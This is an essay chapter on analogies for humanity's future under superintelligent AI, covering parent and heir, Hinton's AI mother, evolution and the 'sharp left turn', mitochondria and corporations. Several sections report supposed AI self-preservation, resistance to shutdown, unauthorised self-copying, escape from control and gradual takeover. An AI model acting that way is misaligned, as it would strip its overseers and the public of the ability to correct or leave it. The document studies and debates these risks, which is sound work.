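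The hopeful forecasts assume that institutions can outlast the balance of power that produced them. British property law did outlast the landowners' control of Parliament, but it had the support of other people whose work mattered. Pensioners depend on workers in the same way, and Gulf citizens depend partly on soldiers and police. If machines did all the work, no human group could provide this support. It would have to come from the AI systems, either because they needed the same laws or because their makers had made respecting people's claims one of their aims. Of the groups compared here, only pensioners did much to shape the people they came to depend on, since they had raised many of them.

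## Parents, children and evolution: what a maker passes on

Parenthood is the most familiar example of someone creating another being, trying to shape it, and then having to live with the result. The comparisons with gorillas and conquerors lack this relationship.

Writers on AI use the relation between maker and made in at least three ways, and people occupy a different place in each.

| Version | Humans correspond to | What the comparison suggests |
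|---|---|---|
| Machines are our children | The parents | The machines will carry on what we value |
| A machine is our mother | The baby | The machine will look after us |
| Developers are like natural selection | The process that made humans | The machines will pursue something else |

### Machines as heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes a future in which machines have displaced the human race. He calls the machines its "artificial progeny" and doesn't regard their success as oblivion. His argument can be set out in five steps:

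1. Humans pass on culture as well as genes, and they store more and more of it outside their bodies, in libraries and computers.
2. Machines will eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
3. Culture will then pass from one generation of machines to the next and will no longer need humans.
4. What is worth preserving in humanity is its culture and its minds, not its biology.
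5. The machines are therefore humanity's heirs, and their rise continues its history.

The first three steps are forecasts, but the fourth is a value judgement, and someone could accept all the forecasts and still reject it. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a review of the book for The New Yorker, reports that Moravec once remarked that he has "no loyalty to DNA". Moravec calls the third step a "genetic takeover", a phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first living things were clay crystals and that carbon-based molecules later took over their role. Even if that happened, the clay crystals, unlike people, had nothing to lose.

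The word "child" makes the fifth step easier to accept, partly because it implies inherited values. A human child gets the capacity for fear, affection and embarrassment from its parents' genes before they teach it anything. A machine gets none of this by descent. AI systems learn detailed descriptions of what people value from human writing, but a system can describe a value without holding it.

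One of Moravec's examples shows how a maker can produce the right behaviour without the value behind it. He proposes robots with internal "pleasure" signals that encourage whatever they are doing and "pain" signals that interrupt it. A large robot that received a pain signal whenever it detected a person would come to avoid people and so be less likely to injure them, but it would have no concern for them. Leithauser complains that Moravec soon drops the quotation marks and writes as if robots felt pain in the human sense.

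Leithauser also doubts that immortal heirs could fully inherit human culture. Readers can connect with *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* across centuries because they share the characters' helplessness before death. The heirs would have the texts, but they might not appreciate much of what people now revere.

Calling machines humanity's children also implies that they have a right to take its place. Children take over from their parents because parents grow old and die. Humanity as a whole has no such lifespan, and it already has human children, whose inheritance the machines would be taking. Even a child can lose the right to inherit. In England and most American states, someone who murders a parent generally can't inherit from them. Moravec himself writes that the machines will have "usurped" humanity, which suggests that they had no right to take its place. A couple who have a child make that choice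 for their own family, whereas a company that built humanity's successor would be making it for everyone.

Moravec's partial answer is that people could become the machines. He imagines a robot surgeon that works through a patient's brain one thin layer at a time. For each layer, the surgeon writes a program that imitates it, and the patient, still awake, presses a button to switch between the program and the living tissue. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue. At the end the skull is empty, but the patient has never lost their train of thought.

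If this preserved the person, the patient would not need an heir. That depends on whether a program that behaves like a brain is the same person. The button can't settle this, because a good enough imitation would report no difference even if it were not the same person. Leithauser thinks that even success would bring a loss, because individuals would escape death but a species whose hopes have always assumed a limited life would vanish.

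### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for his work on neural networks, casts AI as the parent and humans as the child. He told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that any smart AI agent will soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control, so he expects attempts to dominate such agents to fail. His alternative is AI that parents us. Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, which draws on CNN's report of the talk, quotes him as saying that the only model we have of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", and that "if it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

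According to Entrepreneur, Hinton admitted he didn't know how to give a machine maternal instincts, but he urged researchers to work on it. He said the instincts might last because most caring AI mothers wouldn't want people to die, and so wouldn't want to get rid of them. The argument is reasonable, because an agent that cares about someone can foresee that it would protect them less if it stopped caring. But it applies equally to an instinct that is slightly wrong. A machine that cared mainly about keeping people calm would have the same reason to resist correction.

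In 1974, Robert Trivers explained why mothers and their offspring disagree about how much care is enough. A mother passes half her genes to each child, so natural selection favours mothers who weigh their children equally. A child shares on average only half its genes with a full sibling, so selection favours children who count a sibling's loss half as much as their own. Suppose another month of breastfeeding gives a baby 6 units of benefit but takes 8 from its future siblings. The mother does better to stop, but the baby does better if she continues, because it counts its siblings' loss as only 4.

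David Haig applied this reasoning to pregnancy in 1993. The placenta, which grows mainly from the embryo's cells, releases hormones that make the mother's insulin less effective, so more sugar stays in her blood for the foetus. Her body responds by producing more insulin. Cells from the placenta also widen the arteries that supply it, so the mother's body can no longer narrow them to limit the flow. Haig later suggested that babies who wake to feed at night delay the birth of a competing sibling, because frequent breastfeeding suppresses ovulation.

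This research supports Hinton up to a point, because a baby can influence a far more intelligent being without understanding anything. But it influences only a few things, such as when its mother sleeps and how much milk she produces. She decides where they live, who else looks after the baby, whether a doctor operates on it and whether to keep it at all. In 1772, the foundling hospital in Paris took in more than 7,000 abandoned infants, and most children left there died young. Human mothers care intensely for their babies, but their care has always depended partly on circumstances.

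A mother's care also comes from natural selection, not from anything her baby did. Over millions of years, mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. The number of descendants a machine left would not depend on how well it treated people. In Hinton's plan, people are in the baby's position but have to design the machine's maternal instincts themselves, before it becomes too powerful to correct.

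Even natural selection produced a parental instinct that other species can exploit. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick gapes and calls as warbler chicks do. A machine's instinct to care for people would depend on the signs it used to recognise them and their needs, and it might find something that displayed those signs more strongly than people do.

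Like the baby, the rabies virus can control something more intelligent than itself. It has no intelligence, yet it can make a dog bite. Such cases don't offer a better plan for AI, but they suggest that this kind of control works through a particular weakness or response in the more intelligent side. Anyone relying on it has to know that the response exists and will last.

Published criticism has mostly concerned the word "mother". Fortune (2025) described Hinton as invoking ideals of traditional femininity, and TechCentral.ie called the idea sexist, though not necessarily in intent. Hinton could meet this objection by saying "parent", since fathers and adoptive parents also care for babies. But the objection does point to a weakness in the argument. The plan sounds safe because it invokes the ideal of a mother who gives without limit, whereas Trivers's theory predicts limits to what parents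 give.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby has very little agency. TechCentral.ie, writing after a Canadian radio interview with Hinton in February 2026, reports his view that people need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Under his plan, people would give up control of AI and keep only the kind of influence a baby has over its mother.

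The same article reports a second family scene from Hinton, in which a superintelligence might handle people the way an adult handles a three-year-old, by offering the equivalent of sweets. Both scenes are realistic and can happen in the same family.

### A child who grows up

In Hinton's analogy the baby never grows up, but another version of the parent analogy treats human civilisation as a growing child and a superintelligence as a parent that tries to make it more independent. The parent prevents disasters but lets the child make small mistakes, withdraws support as the child becomes more competent, and respects values that differ from its own. Its proponents reject Moravec's assumption that AI will succeed humanity. They think humanity's proper successor is a flourishing humanity.

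This is a more attractive goal than permanent infancy, and it lets us judge a machine's conduct by whether people can do more for themselves over time. But human parents know roughly what an adult is because they became adults themselves, and their children usually catch up with them within twenty years. People might never catch up with a superintelligence, however well it taught them. The superintelligence would then have to decide how much independence suits a child that will always know less, which is the problem Conitzer's imaginary humans faced with their ants.

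A guardian that decides when its ward is ready for independence may also never decide that it is. After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of what it called advanced nations, on the grounds that their peoples could not yet stand by themselves. Iraq became formally independent in 1932, but South Africa did not leave what is now Namibia until 1990, after a long war. The guardians were supposed to act like parents, but they had their own interests and they judged the ward's progress. A well-designed superintelligence might have no such interests, but people would still need a way to leave its care without its permission.

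### Natural selection as the maker

In the third version, people are the makers and fail to pass on what they intended. Nate Soares takes the example from human evolution in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Natural selection favoured our ancestors according to their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings that was usually enough to spread their genes. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they kept pursuing the old pleasures instead, and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

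Soares expects something similar with AI. Developers train a system until it behaves well in every situation they can test. At some point its abilities begin to extend far beyond those situations, in what he calls a "sharp left turn", but its good behaviour does not. In his example, an imaginary company trains its system to let the operators remove it from video games and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy, but the system then becomes much more capable and starts trying to avoid being shut down.

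He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on evolution. A mistaken belief leads to failed predictions in any environment, so many kinds of training push a system towards the same accurate ways of thinking. Nothing comparable pushes it towards the aims its makers intended. If two systems reason equally well but want different things, the facts will not correct what either one wants.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, also from 2022, Soares separates a modest claim from a more controversial one. The modest claim is that people don't pursue fitness as such. He imagines an offer to replace people's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that finds safe, fertile places more efficiently. Most people would refuse, even if accepting would give them more descendants. People do love their children, but most would go on loving them if the children somehow exchanged their genes for silicon.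 Moravec's lack of loyalty to DNA is an example of the same indifference to the one thing selection favoured.

The controversial claim is that a future run by machines would not be good if they cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. Soares argues that a small mismatch between two sets of aims grows when a powerful agent pursues one set to the extreme. Contraception alone isn't enough evidence for this, because most people who use it still have children, and the human population has grown from a few million foragers to more than eight billion.

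Some writers therefore think the example supports the opposite conclusion. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) treats humanity's spread as a success for evolution and notes that something like the condom has existed for at least 5,000 years. But women in most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady, so whether selection "succeeded" depends on when one checks.

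The analogy with evolution also depends on treating natural selection as if it had a goal, which it doesn't. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that it is technically incorrect to say evolution optimised humans for fitness. Traits spread when they happen to help their bearers reproduce, and fitness measures how strongly this happens. Soares accepts that evolution can't want anything but thinks this isn't reassuring, because a machine might likewise find human wishes too incoherent to count as clear goals. Unlike natural selection, though, developers can say what they want, notice when a system does something else and try again.

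### Separate training runs

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a more technical objection. Soares's argument depends on a case where a system learns in one setting and then behaves differently in another. Pope denies that human history contains one, because each person starts with a new brain, which learns throughout life from rewards and from its own mistaken predictions. Ancient foragers and modern people are different "training runs" of a similar design on different experience, not one trained system moved to a new setting, so it is no surprise that they want different things.

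Pope also explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. He assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one adjustment in that time. Before culture, nearly everything an animal had learned disappeared when it died. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. This estimate is rough because it treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of selection.

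On this account, the jump came from a huge waste of learning that AI developers already avoid. Developers adjust a system directly throughout its training, rather than leaving it to learn billions of lessons alone before making one small change to its design. To repeat evolution's result, Pope writes, they would have to build a second learning process inside the first, leave human values out of its aims, give it billions of times more resources and let it run unsupervised. He still thinks AI could progress very fast, for example if AI systems took over AI research, but he expects alignment methods to keep working if that happens.

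*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* accepts that fresh brains with new experience would explain the difference in aims, but argues that this is no more reassuring, because it means that what a system wants depends heavily on the details of its training, and developers keep training more capable systems in new ways on new data. It also objects to the word "no" in Pope's title. If humans consciously pursued fitness, that would have been good news for anyone trying to pass on an aim, so the fact that they don't must be at least slightly bad news.

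That is correct as a point about evidence, but it leaves open how strong the evidence is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that makers' aims usually don't carry over, and judges the human case to be one and a half times as likely if they don't as if they do. That probability should then rise to 60 per cent. If Pope is right about the mechanism, the ratio is much closer to one and the probability should hardly change.

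*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a 2025 review of the debate, concedes that natural selection is a poor match for AI training and tries to repair the comparison. It describes a hypothetical designer named Ev who built the first modern humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them brains that learn, along with built-in drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tested the design in Africa, and it worked. She returns in 2025 to find people drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

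Ev's position is closer to a developer's, because she chooses the drives and leaves the rest to learning. The story also holds up against Pope's objection, because her creations surprise her even though every generation is made up of new individuals. Most of what surprised her came from human inventions, which gave people options that didn't exist when she ran her tests. An AI system that kept making discoveries could likewise give itself options that didn't exist when it was tested.

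Ev was absent for 100,000 years, however, whereas developers can check on a machine every day, and the review acknowledges that such supervision would make a considerable difference. Optimists add that people can give instructions about things they don't know how to do. Someone who couldn't make a new plague can still tell a machine not to make one. The disagreement is then about whether the machine would still want to follow such instructions after it had learned things nobody foresaw. Neither Ev's story nor the real history of contraception can answer that, because humans never received instructions from natural selection or agreed to follow any.

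### Breeding as a middle case

Soares returned to the evolution analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their examples include a taste for ice cream and the peacock's tail, which would have been hard to predict from the process that produced them. The company Mechanize objects in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers no empirically testable theory.

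*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as a better analogy. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI systems, slightly changes each of a system's internal settings in whatever direction reduces its errors. Developers choose the examples and what to reward, much as breeders choose a dog's surroundings and which dogs mate. The comparison is fairly encouraging, because most breeds rarely attack people unprompted. Gradient descent is also more precise than breeding, because breeders have to wait for a useful mutation. An AI system can also represent ideas such as human welfare, which a dog's genes don't contain.

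But the essay doesn't claim that dogs prove the method safe. A superintelligent dog might replace its owners with artificial ones that threw the ball more often. A system can also understand its makers' wishes without adopting them. Researchers have found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Dog breeding gave no reason to expect this. Such experiments are better evidence about what developers pass on than dog breeding or people's use of condoms, although the systems tested are less capable than the ones in dispute.

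### Makers who become dependants

The direction of the comparison largely determines the forecast. Moravec begins with parents who have already passed on what matters, and Hinton begins with a mother who already cares. Soares chooses a maker that had no intentions and could not check its work. Each comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether people can shape a superintelligence's aims.

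People building AI would start as its makers and might later depend on it. Ageing parents go through the same change with their children, so they are a closer match than a young mother or a baby. In medieval England, some peasants handed their land to a son or daughter under an agreement that listed the grain, clothing and lodging they would receive in return. The manor court recorded the agreement, and a parent who didn't get what the heir had promised could ask the court to enforce it or return the land.

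These parents had spent twenty years shaping their heirs, knew them well and shared their nature, yet some still wanted the terms in writing. They settled the terms before giving up the land, while they could still withhold it. The agreement protected them because the court had more power than the heir. A superintelligence might be more powerful than any court. If so, an agreement would bind it only if its makers had already given it a reason to keep its word.

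## Cells, corporations and states: people as parts of a larger agent

Some writers compare the future with cases in which two sides merge, or in which people already belong to something larger, such as a company or a state. A parent and an heir, by contrast, remain two people whatever agreements they make. If people and machines came to form one agent, neither would conquer or replace the other, and the forecast would be about what happens to the parts.

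Vinge took this picture from the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued from the 1960s onwards that complex cells arose when simpler ones began living inside others. He cites her case that mutualism, a partnership that benefits both sides, is a great force in evolution, and suggests that superhuman minds could emerge from people working closely with computers. One of his proposed projects would link a team through a local network and treat its activity as a "combination organism". Much faster links might eventually let minds copy and merge pieces of themselves. Vinge thinks ordinary ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they assume isolated minds with slow connections between them.

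He doesn't expect everyone to merge at once. He writes that amplifying the intelligence of individual people creates "a rather sinister elite". There would then be two separate parties again, enhanced and unenhanced, both of human origin.

### What became of the mitochondrion

Mitochondria are small structures that release energy from food inside nearly all complex cells. They descend from a free-living bacterium that began living inside another microbe, an archaeon, more than a billion years ago. According to *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes*, the bacterium started with all the genes it needed to live independently. Many duplicated what the host could already do and soon disappeared. Others moved into the host's nucleus, where harmful mutations are less likely to build up.

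A mitochondrion now contains at least 1,000 kinds of protein but has the genes for very few of them. *Ribosomal protein L10 is encoded in the mitochondrial genome* gives a range from 67 protein-coding genes in *Reclinomonas*, a single-celled organism, to 3 in the malaria parasite. Human mitochondria have 13, about 1 per cent of what they need. *MitoCOGs* compares thousands of mitochondrial genomes and suggests that most of the gene loss happened before the last common ancestor of all living complex cells.

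*Keeping mtDNA in Shape between Generations* points out that only a minority of the missing genes literally "moved to the nucleus", as biologists often put it. In mice and humans, only about 35 per cent of the proteins sent to the mitochondria closely match those of a related bacterium. Most of the others come from nuclear genes with a different origin, which replaced or supplemented what the original bacterium had supplied. The host therefore provided many of the genes itself, in addition to those it took over from the bacterium.

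John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made this kind of change part of a general theory in 1995. In a major transition, as *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains, things that could once reproduce independently can reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. This is how single cells became animals and plants, and solitary insects became colonies. Biologists call this a transition in individuality when the new wholes differ from one another, reproduce and pass on their differences, so that natural selection acts on the wholes.

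### Whether people and AI could reproduce as one

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg applied the theory to AI in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, an opinion article published in the journal PNAS in September 2025. Bownds (2025), a blog post with the same title, reproduces the opening. Rainey and Hochberg argue that people and AI could come to depend on each other so much that selection would act on the combination. They describe an AI system that spreads through the world's institutions, learns from people and shapes them in turn, but doesn't reproduce. Humans would supply energy and reproduction while the AI served as the informational hub, according to *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. The press release lists early signs, including AI's influence on people's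 choice of partner and their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

These signs are evidence of dependence, which is not enough for a transition. Most people would starve without farming, but a farmer and a wheat field aren't one individual. Rainey and Hochberg themselves note that AI resembles agriculture and language more than it resembles the bacterium, because people made it and it had no independent lineage to merge with theirs. A single worldwide system also leaves no alternatives for selection to act on.

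Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, largely concedes this last point. An AI system that persists without reproducing could change which humans leave more descendants, but the combination of human and AI would still have no offspring. He describes two other routes that could produce a true evolutionary individual. AI systems might copy themselves, vary and form partnerships with people, as the bacterium did with its host. Alternatively, each child might inherit an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. He considers this second route the clearest candidate.

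*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how an outside rule can start such a process. Researchers mixed two strains of a bacterium in 60 small wells. The strains were the same except that one glowed red and the other green, so an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the surviving wells at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest wells, both strains survived. The bacteria had no tendency to cooperate, but the researchers' rule made each mixture reproduce as a unit.

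For people, the rule might be a law that everyone must carry an AI device and that children receive copies of their parents' algorithms. People and AI systems that did well together would leave more children and more copies of those systems. Rainey expects the partners to grow so dependent on each other that the law would eventually become unnecessary. He also worries that someone might write such a law with bad intentions.

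The time this would take is a serious difficulty. The bacteria completed 35 rounds in 70 days, but 35 human generations of 25 years would take 875 years. AI systems change every few months, so a child's inherited system would be badly out of date unless its maker kept updating it. If the maker sent everyone the same update, the child's system would come to resemble everybody else's rather than its parents', and it would lose the inheritance that the theory requires.

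In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a published response to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) adds that an evolutionary individual need not have a mind of its own. Shi ranks human–AI relations in five levels. At the lowest, a person uses AI as a tool and could stop without having to think differently. At the highest, person and AI would maintain and revise a shared memory of events that would guide both over time. Shi finds no established case of the highest level. A navigation system, for example, can remain outside a person's thinking even if they cannot get around without it. The distinction between an evolutionary individual and a mind matters for Vinge's use of Margulis, because he was predicting a new kind of mind, and the merger that produced complex cells is evidence only about new kinds of body.

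Szathmáry, who helped to found the theory, sees a different possible outcome. His article with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels, described in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, warns that AI systems able to evolve might replace or dominate people. Breeders made farm animals easier to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems escape control. Any imperfect limit on copying would favour the systems best at getting round it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

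The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close this danger is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They accept that this behaviour did not evolve, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. The theory of major transitions therefore doesn't favour a merger over a takeover. Biologists who accept the theory disagree about which to expect, and their disagreement is mostly about AI.

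### Whether the mitochondrion gained or lost

If people and AI merged, people might end up in the mitochondrion's position. When an archaeon and a bacterium merged to form the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies its energy. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that having created AI would not protect people, because selection would act on the combination regardless of where its parts came from.

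The bacterium that became the mitochondrion did very well in terms of survival. Its descendants live in nearly every animal, plant and fungus, and many human cells contain hundreds or thousands of them. Its free-living relatives have clearly not done badly either, and it is hard to say which are more numerous. At a generous 10 million billion mitochondria per person, humanity carries about 8 × 10^25. A 2002 estimate put SAR11, a group of ocean bacteria from the same broad class as the mitochondrion's ancestor, at about 2.4 × 10^28, or 300 times as many. Other animals, plants and algae would add enormously to the mitochondrial total, but there is no reliable count.

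The mitochondrion lost almost all of its independence. It can't live or reproduce outside a cell, and the cell digests mitochondria that no longer work properly. This seems to be a common result for bacteria that enter other cells. *Metabolic Contributions of an Alphaproteobacterial Endosymbiont in the Apicomplexan Cardiosporidium cionae* describes such bacteria as rarely gaining any long-term benefit.

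The word "mutualism" can also make the partnership's origin sound too friendly. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* places such partnerships on a continuum from exploitation to mutual benefit, and discusses whether the mitochondrion's ancestor was a parasite or the host farmed it. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, find little direct evidence that both sides benefit from such arrangements. In their mathematical model, each partner evolves to extract more from the other, often resulting in a stalemate.

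Some of this conflict has lasted to the present. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through the seed, not the pollen, so making pollen doesn't help mitochondrial genes spread. In many species, mitochondria have evolved genes that stop the plant from making pollen, and the nucleus has evolved genes that restore it. Parts can still have opposed interests after a merger, and even a part with only a few dozen genes can cause trouble for the whole.

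Hochberg is fairly relaxed about the prospect. He says in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's release that many great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation". But stability benefits the whole, not necessarily its parts. A healthy human body disposes of tens of billions of its own cells every day, which helps keep it alive. Because people, unlike cells, have wishes that can be frustrated, a change that biologists would rightly call a success for the combined organism could still be a disaster for the people in it.

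Someone who cares mainly that humanity continues could therefore accept the mitochondrion's fate, while someone who wants people to be able to refuse or leave could not. Knowing the biology of what happened to the bacterium doesn't settle which of these matters more.

### Companies as slow AI

Companies already combine many people into one unit and compete with one another. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* acknowledges that they don't ordinarily reproduce, but suggests that AI could change this if a firm's routines, training and decisions existed as software that someone could copy into a new firm with new staff. The new firm would resemble its parent closely enough for market competition to act like natural selection, and firms might choose employees for their willingness to follow the software.

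Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that a society or a stand of aspen trees can beat its rivals by growing faster or lasting longer, but that complex adaptations come from reproduction, where many offspring vary and selection keeps the better ones. Human societies rarely reproduce this way, so he concludes that they are not evolutionary individuals, however much their members depend on one another. By the same reasoning, a company that grows by buying its competitors is not an evolutionary individual either.

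But something can pursue aims without reproducing. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has suggested that corporations are in some ways a good analogy for AI, because they consist of people but often pursue something other than a simple average of what those people want. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown how this can happen even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose three directors agree that their company should launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable.

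| Director | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on safety and profit separately, both pass by two votes to one and the company launches the product, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The voting procedure produces this result without any interference from outside the company.

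In his 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the future!*, the novelist Charlie Stross called corporations old, slow AIs. Companies have different purposes, but they all pursue revenue because they need it to survive. Hinton similarly argues that AI agents with different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals. Stross treats the history of companies as evidence of how AIs would behave.

Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, drew nearly the opposite lesson in an essay for BuzzFeed News that same month. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries that covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this story believable because they know companies that pursue growth in the same way. He says such companies lack insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. Their employees may have it, but the market doesn't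 reward them for using it. Chiang concludes that fear of superintelligence is largely a fear of unrestrained capitalism.

He may be right about where the fear comes from, but that doesn't show the fear is mistaken. If people can build companies that pursue one goal regardless of the damage, they might build machines that do so too, especially if those companies are building the machines.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in The Economist in 2023 that language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a vast amount of scattered human knowledge to something people can use. The economist Friedrich Hayek's classic example, from 1945, is the price of tin. If a tin mine closes, the price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin without needing to know why. A bureaucracy does something similar when it reduces a person's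 complicated life to a few boxes on a form. Farrell and Shalizi think that people have lived among these inhuman systems for centuries, and that the urgent question is how AI will interact with them.

Their comparison assumes less than Cotra's or Stross's, because a market has no goal. The price of tin can ruin a town without aiming to, and it wouldn't resist if everyone stopped using tin. Markets are good evidence that people can depend on a system no one fully understands or directs, but poor evidence about a machine that makes plans.

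States are closer to agents because their governments can decide to go to war or sign a treaty. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man in *Leviathan* (1651). The historian David Runciman takes up this idea in *The Handover* (2023) and suggests that the creation of modern states and companies was a first singularity. People gave these artificial agents enormous power and mostly became richer and safer, although states with the same basic design also organised genocides.

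### Staff, speed and courts

The usual reply to these comparisons is that companies are made of people, work at human speed and are subject to the law. Each of these traits limits how much we can learn about a superintelligence from companies.

A company can divide a task among thousands of people and choose the best of their ideas, but it can't easily produce an idea that is beyond all of them. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted over the internet on moves in a chess game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won, even though strong young players advised the voters and they had a day for each move. Genewein and colleagues' standard for a superintelligence is that it would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, so even a very large company would fall short.

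The human staff of a company can also refuse orders, leak documents or resign. This restrains the company, but only while it needs its staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same point about governments. A company that replaced its staff with AI would be free of this restraint and would keep its property and legal rights.

A corporation takes months to complete a merger or build a factory, which gives journalists, regulators and rivals time to find out and react. But companies have already given some decisions to much faster machines. In August 2012 faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes, before its staff could work out what was wrong.

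Courts can fine a company, and governments can break it up or dissolve it. The East India Company shows that this power is real but can work slowly. The company began as a group of London merchants in 1600. By 1803 it ruled large parts of India and had an army of about 260,000 men, twice the size of Britain's. The British government took over its territories in 1858, after a huge rebellion, and the company was dissolved in 1874. It lost its power because a stronger state had authority over it. A powerful state has no such authority above it, and a market isn't a legal entity that anyone can sue.

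### Control without a handover

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost its genes piecemeal, as some vanished and others moved to the nucleus, and no single loss made it part of the cell. In an analogy with conquest, by contrast, control passes from one side to the other, sometimes on a particular day. A company could change as gradually as the bacterium did if its managers let software sort job applications one year, set prices the next and later decide which branches to close. Each decision might be sensible, but eventually it might be unclear whether the managers or the software ran the company.

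This matters in practice because many plans for keeping AI safe rely on noticing when control is about to change hands. A rule that people must be able to switch a system off is much less useful if hospitals, banks and power stations would stop working without it.

But people can take many small decisions without realising where they lead and still be responsible for them. In Britain, companies became common partly because Parliament allowed people to form them by simple registration in 1844 and limited shareholders' liability in 1855. Ministers could have chosen other rules. Describing companies as slow AI can hide this by drawing attention away from the directors and shareholders who benefit. Shi similarly argues that, with present AI systems, responsibility should stay with people and institutions unless there is independent evidence that a system can bear it.

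A larger whole does not always need more control over its parts. Yohay Carmel, who thinks human societies may be going through a transition in individuality, predicts that they will regulate their members more and more. Nejad Kourki responds by citing the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who found that some early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine became large and complex without much control from the top.

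People also differ from mitochondria in how easily they can leave the larger agent. An employee can resign and find another job. Leaving a state is harder, because another state has to let the person in. Hardly anyone could live entirely outside the market. How easily people could leave a combination of people and AI would depend on whether they had kept the skills, land and equipment to manage without it.

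## Comparing the analogies, and whether they can support a forecast

The table below applies the four questions from the first section to each analogy. In each row, the party that stands for humanity comes first, and "the other side" is the party that stands for the machines.

| Humanity's place, and the other side | Are they separate agents? | What gives the other side power? | Did humanity's side shape its aims? | What does humanity's side keep? |
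|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers and farmers | Yes, but nobody directs either side | Faster population growth | No | A share of later ancestry |
| Gorillas and humans | Yes | Intelligence, culture and cooperation | No | The forest that people leave them |
| Ants and humans | Yes | Size, tools and knowledge | No | Places people don't need |
| Ants and the humans they have aligned | Yes | Knowledge | Yes | Whatever they know to ask for |
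| Pets and owners | Yes | Ownership and control of breeding | Very little | Care |
| Livestock and farmers | Yes | Ownership and control of breeding | No | Upkeep while they are useful |
| Protected wildlife and conservationists | Yes | Law, money and rangers | No | Safety while the interest lasts |
| Conquered peoples and conquerors | Yes, with several parties on each side | Weapons, experience, allies and disease | No | Numbers, labour and local knowledge |
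| Humans and visiting aliens | Yes | Technology, by assumption | No | Unknown |
| Horses and engines | No, the farmer decides | Lower cost | No | Nothing to bargain with |
| Pensioners and workers | Yes | Doing the work | In part, as parents | Legal claims and votes |
| Landowners and industrialists | Yes | New wealth | Very little | Property, under laws that others need too |
| Oil-state citizens and rulers | Yes | Income that does not depend on citizens | Very little | Payments and the threat of unrest |
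| Ageing parents and heirs | Yes | Possession of the land | In part | Terms that a court will enforce |
| A baby and its mother | Barely | Strength, skill and knowledge | No, natural selection did | Influence through her instincts |
| Natural selection and humans | No, selection has no aims | Reasoning and invention | Yes, without intending to | Nothing |
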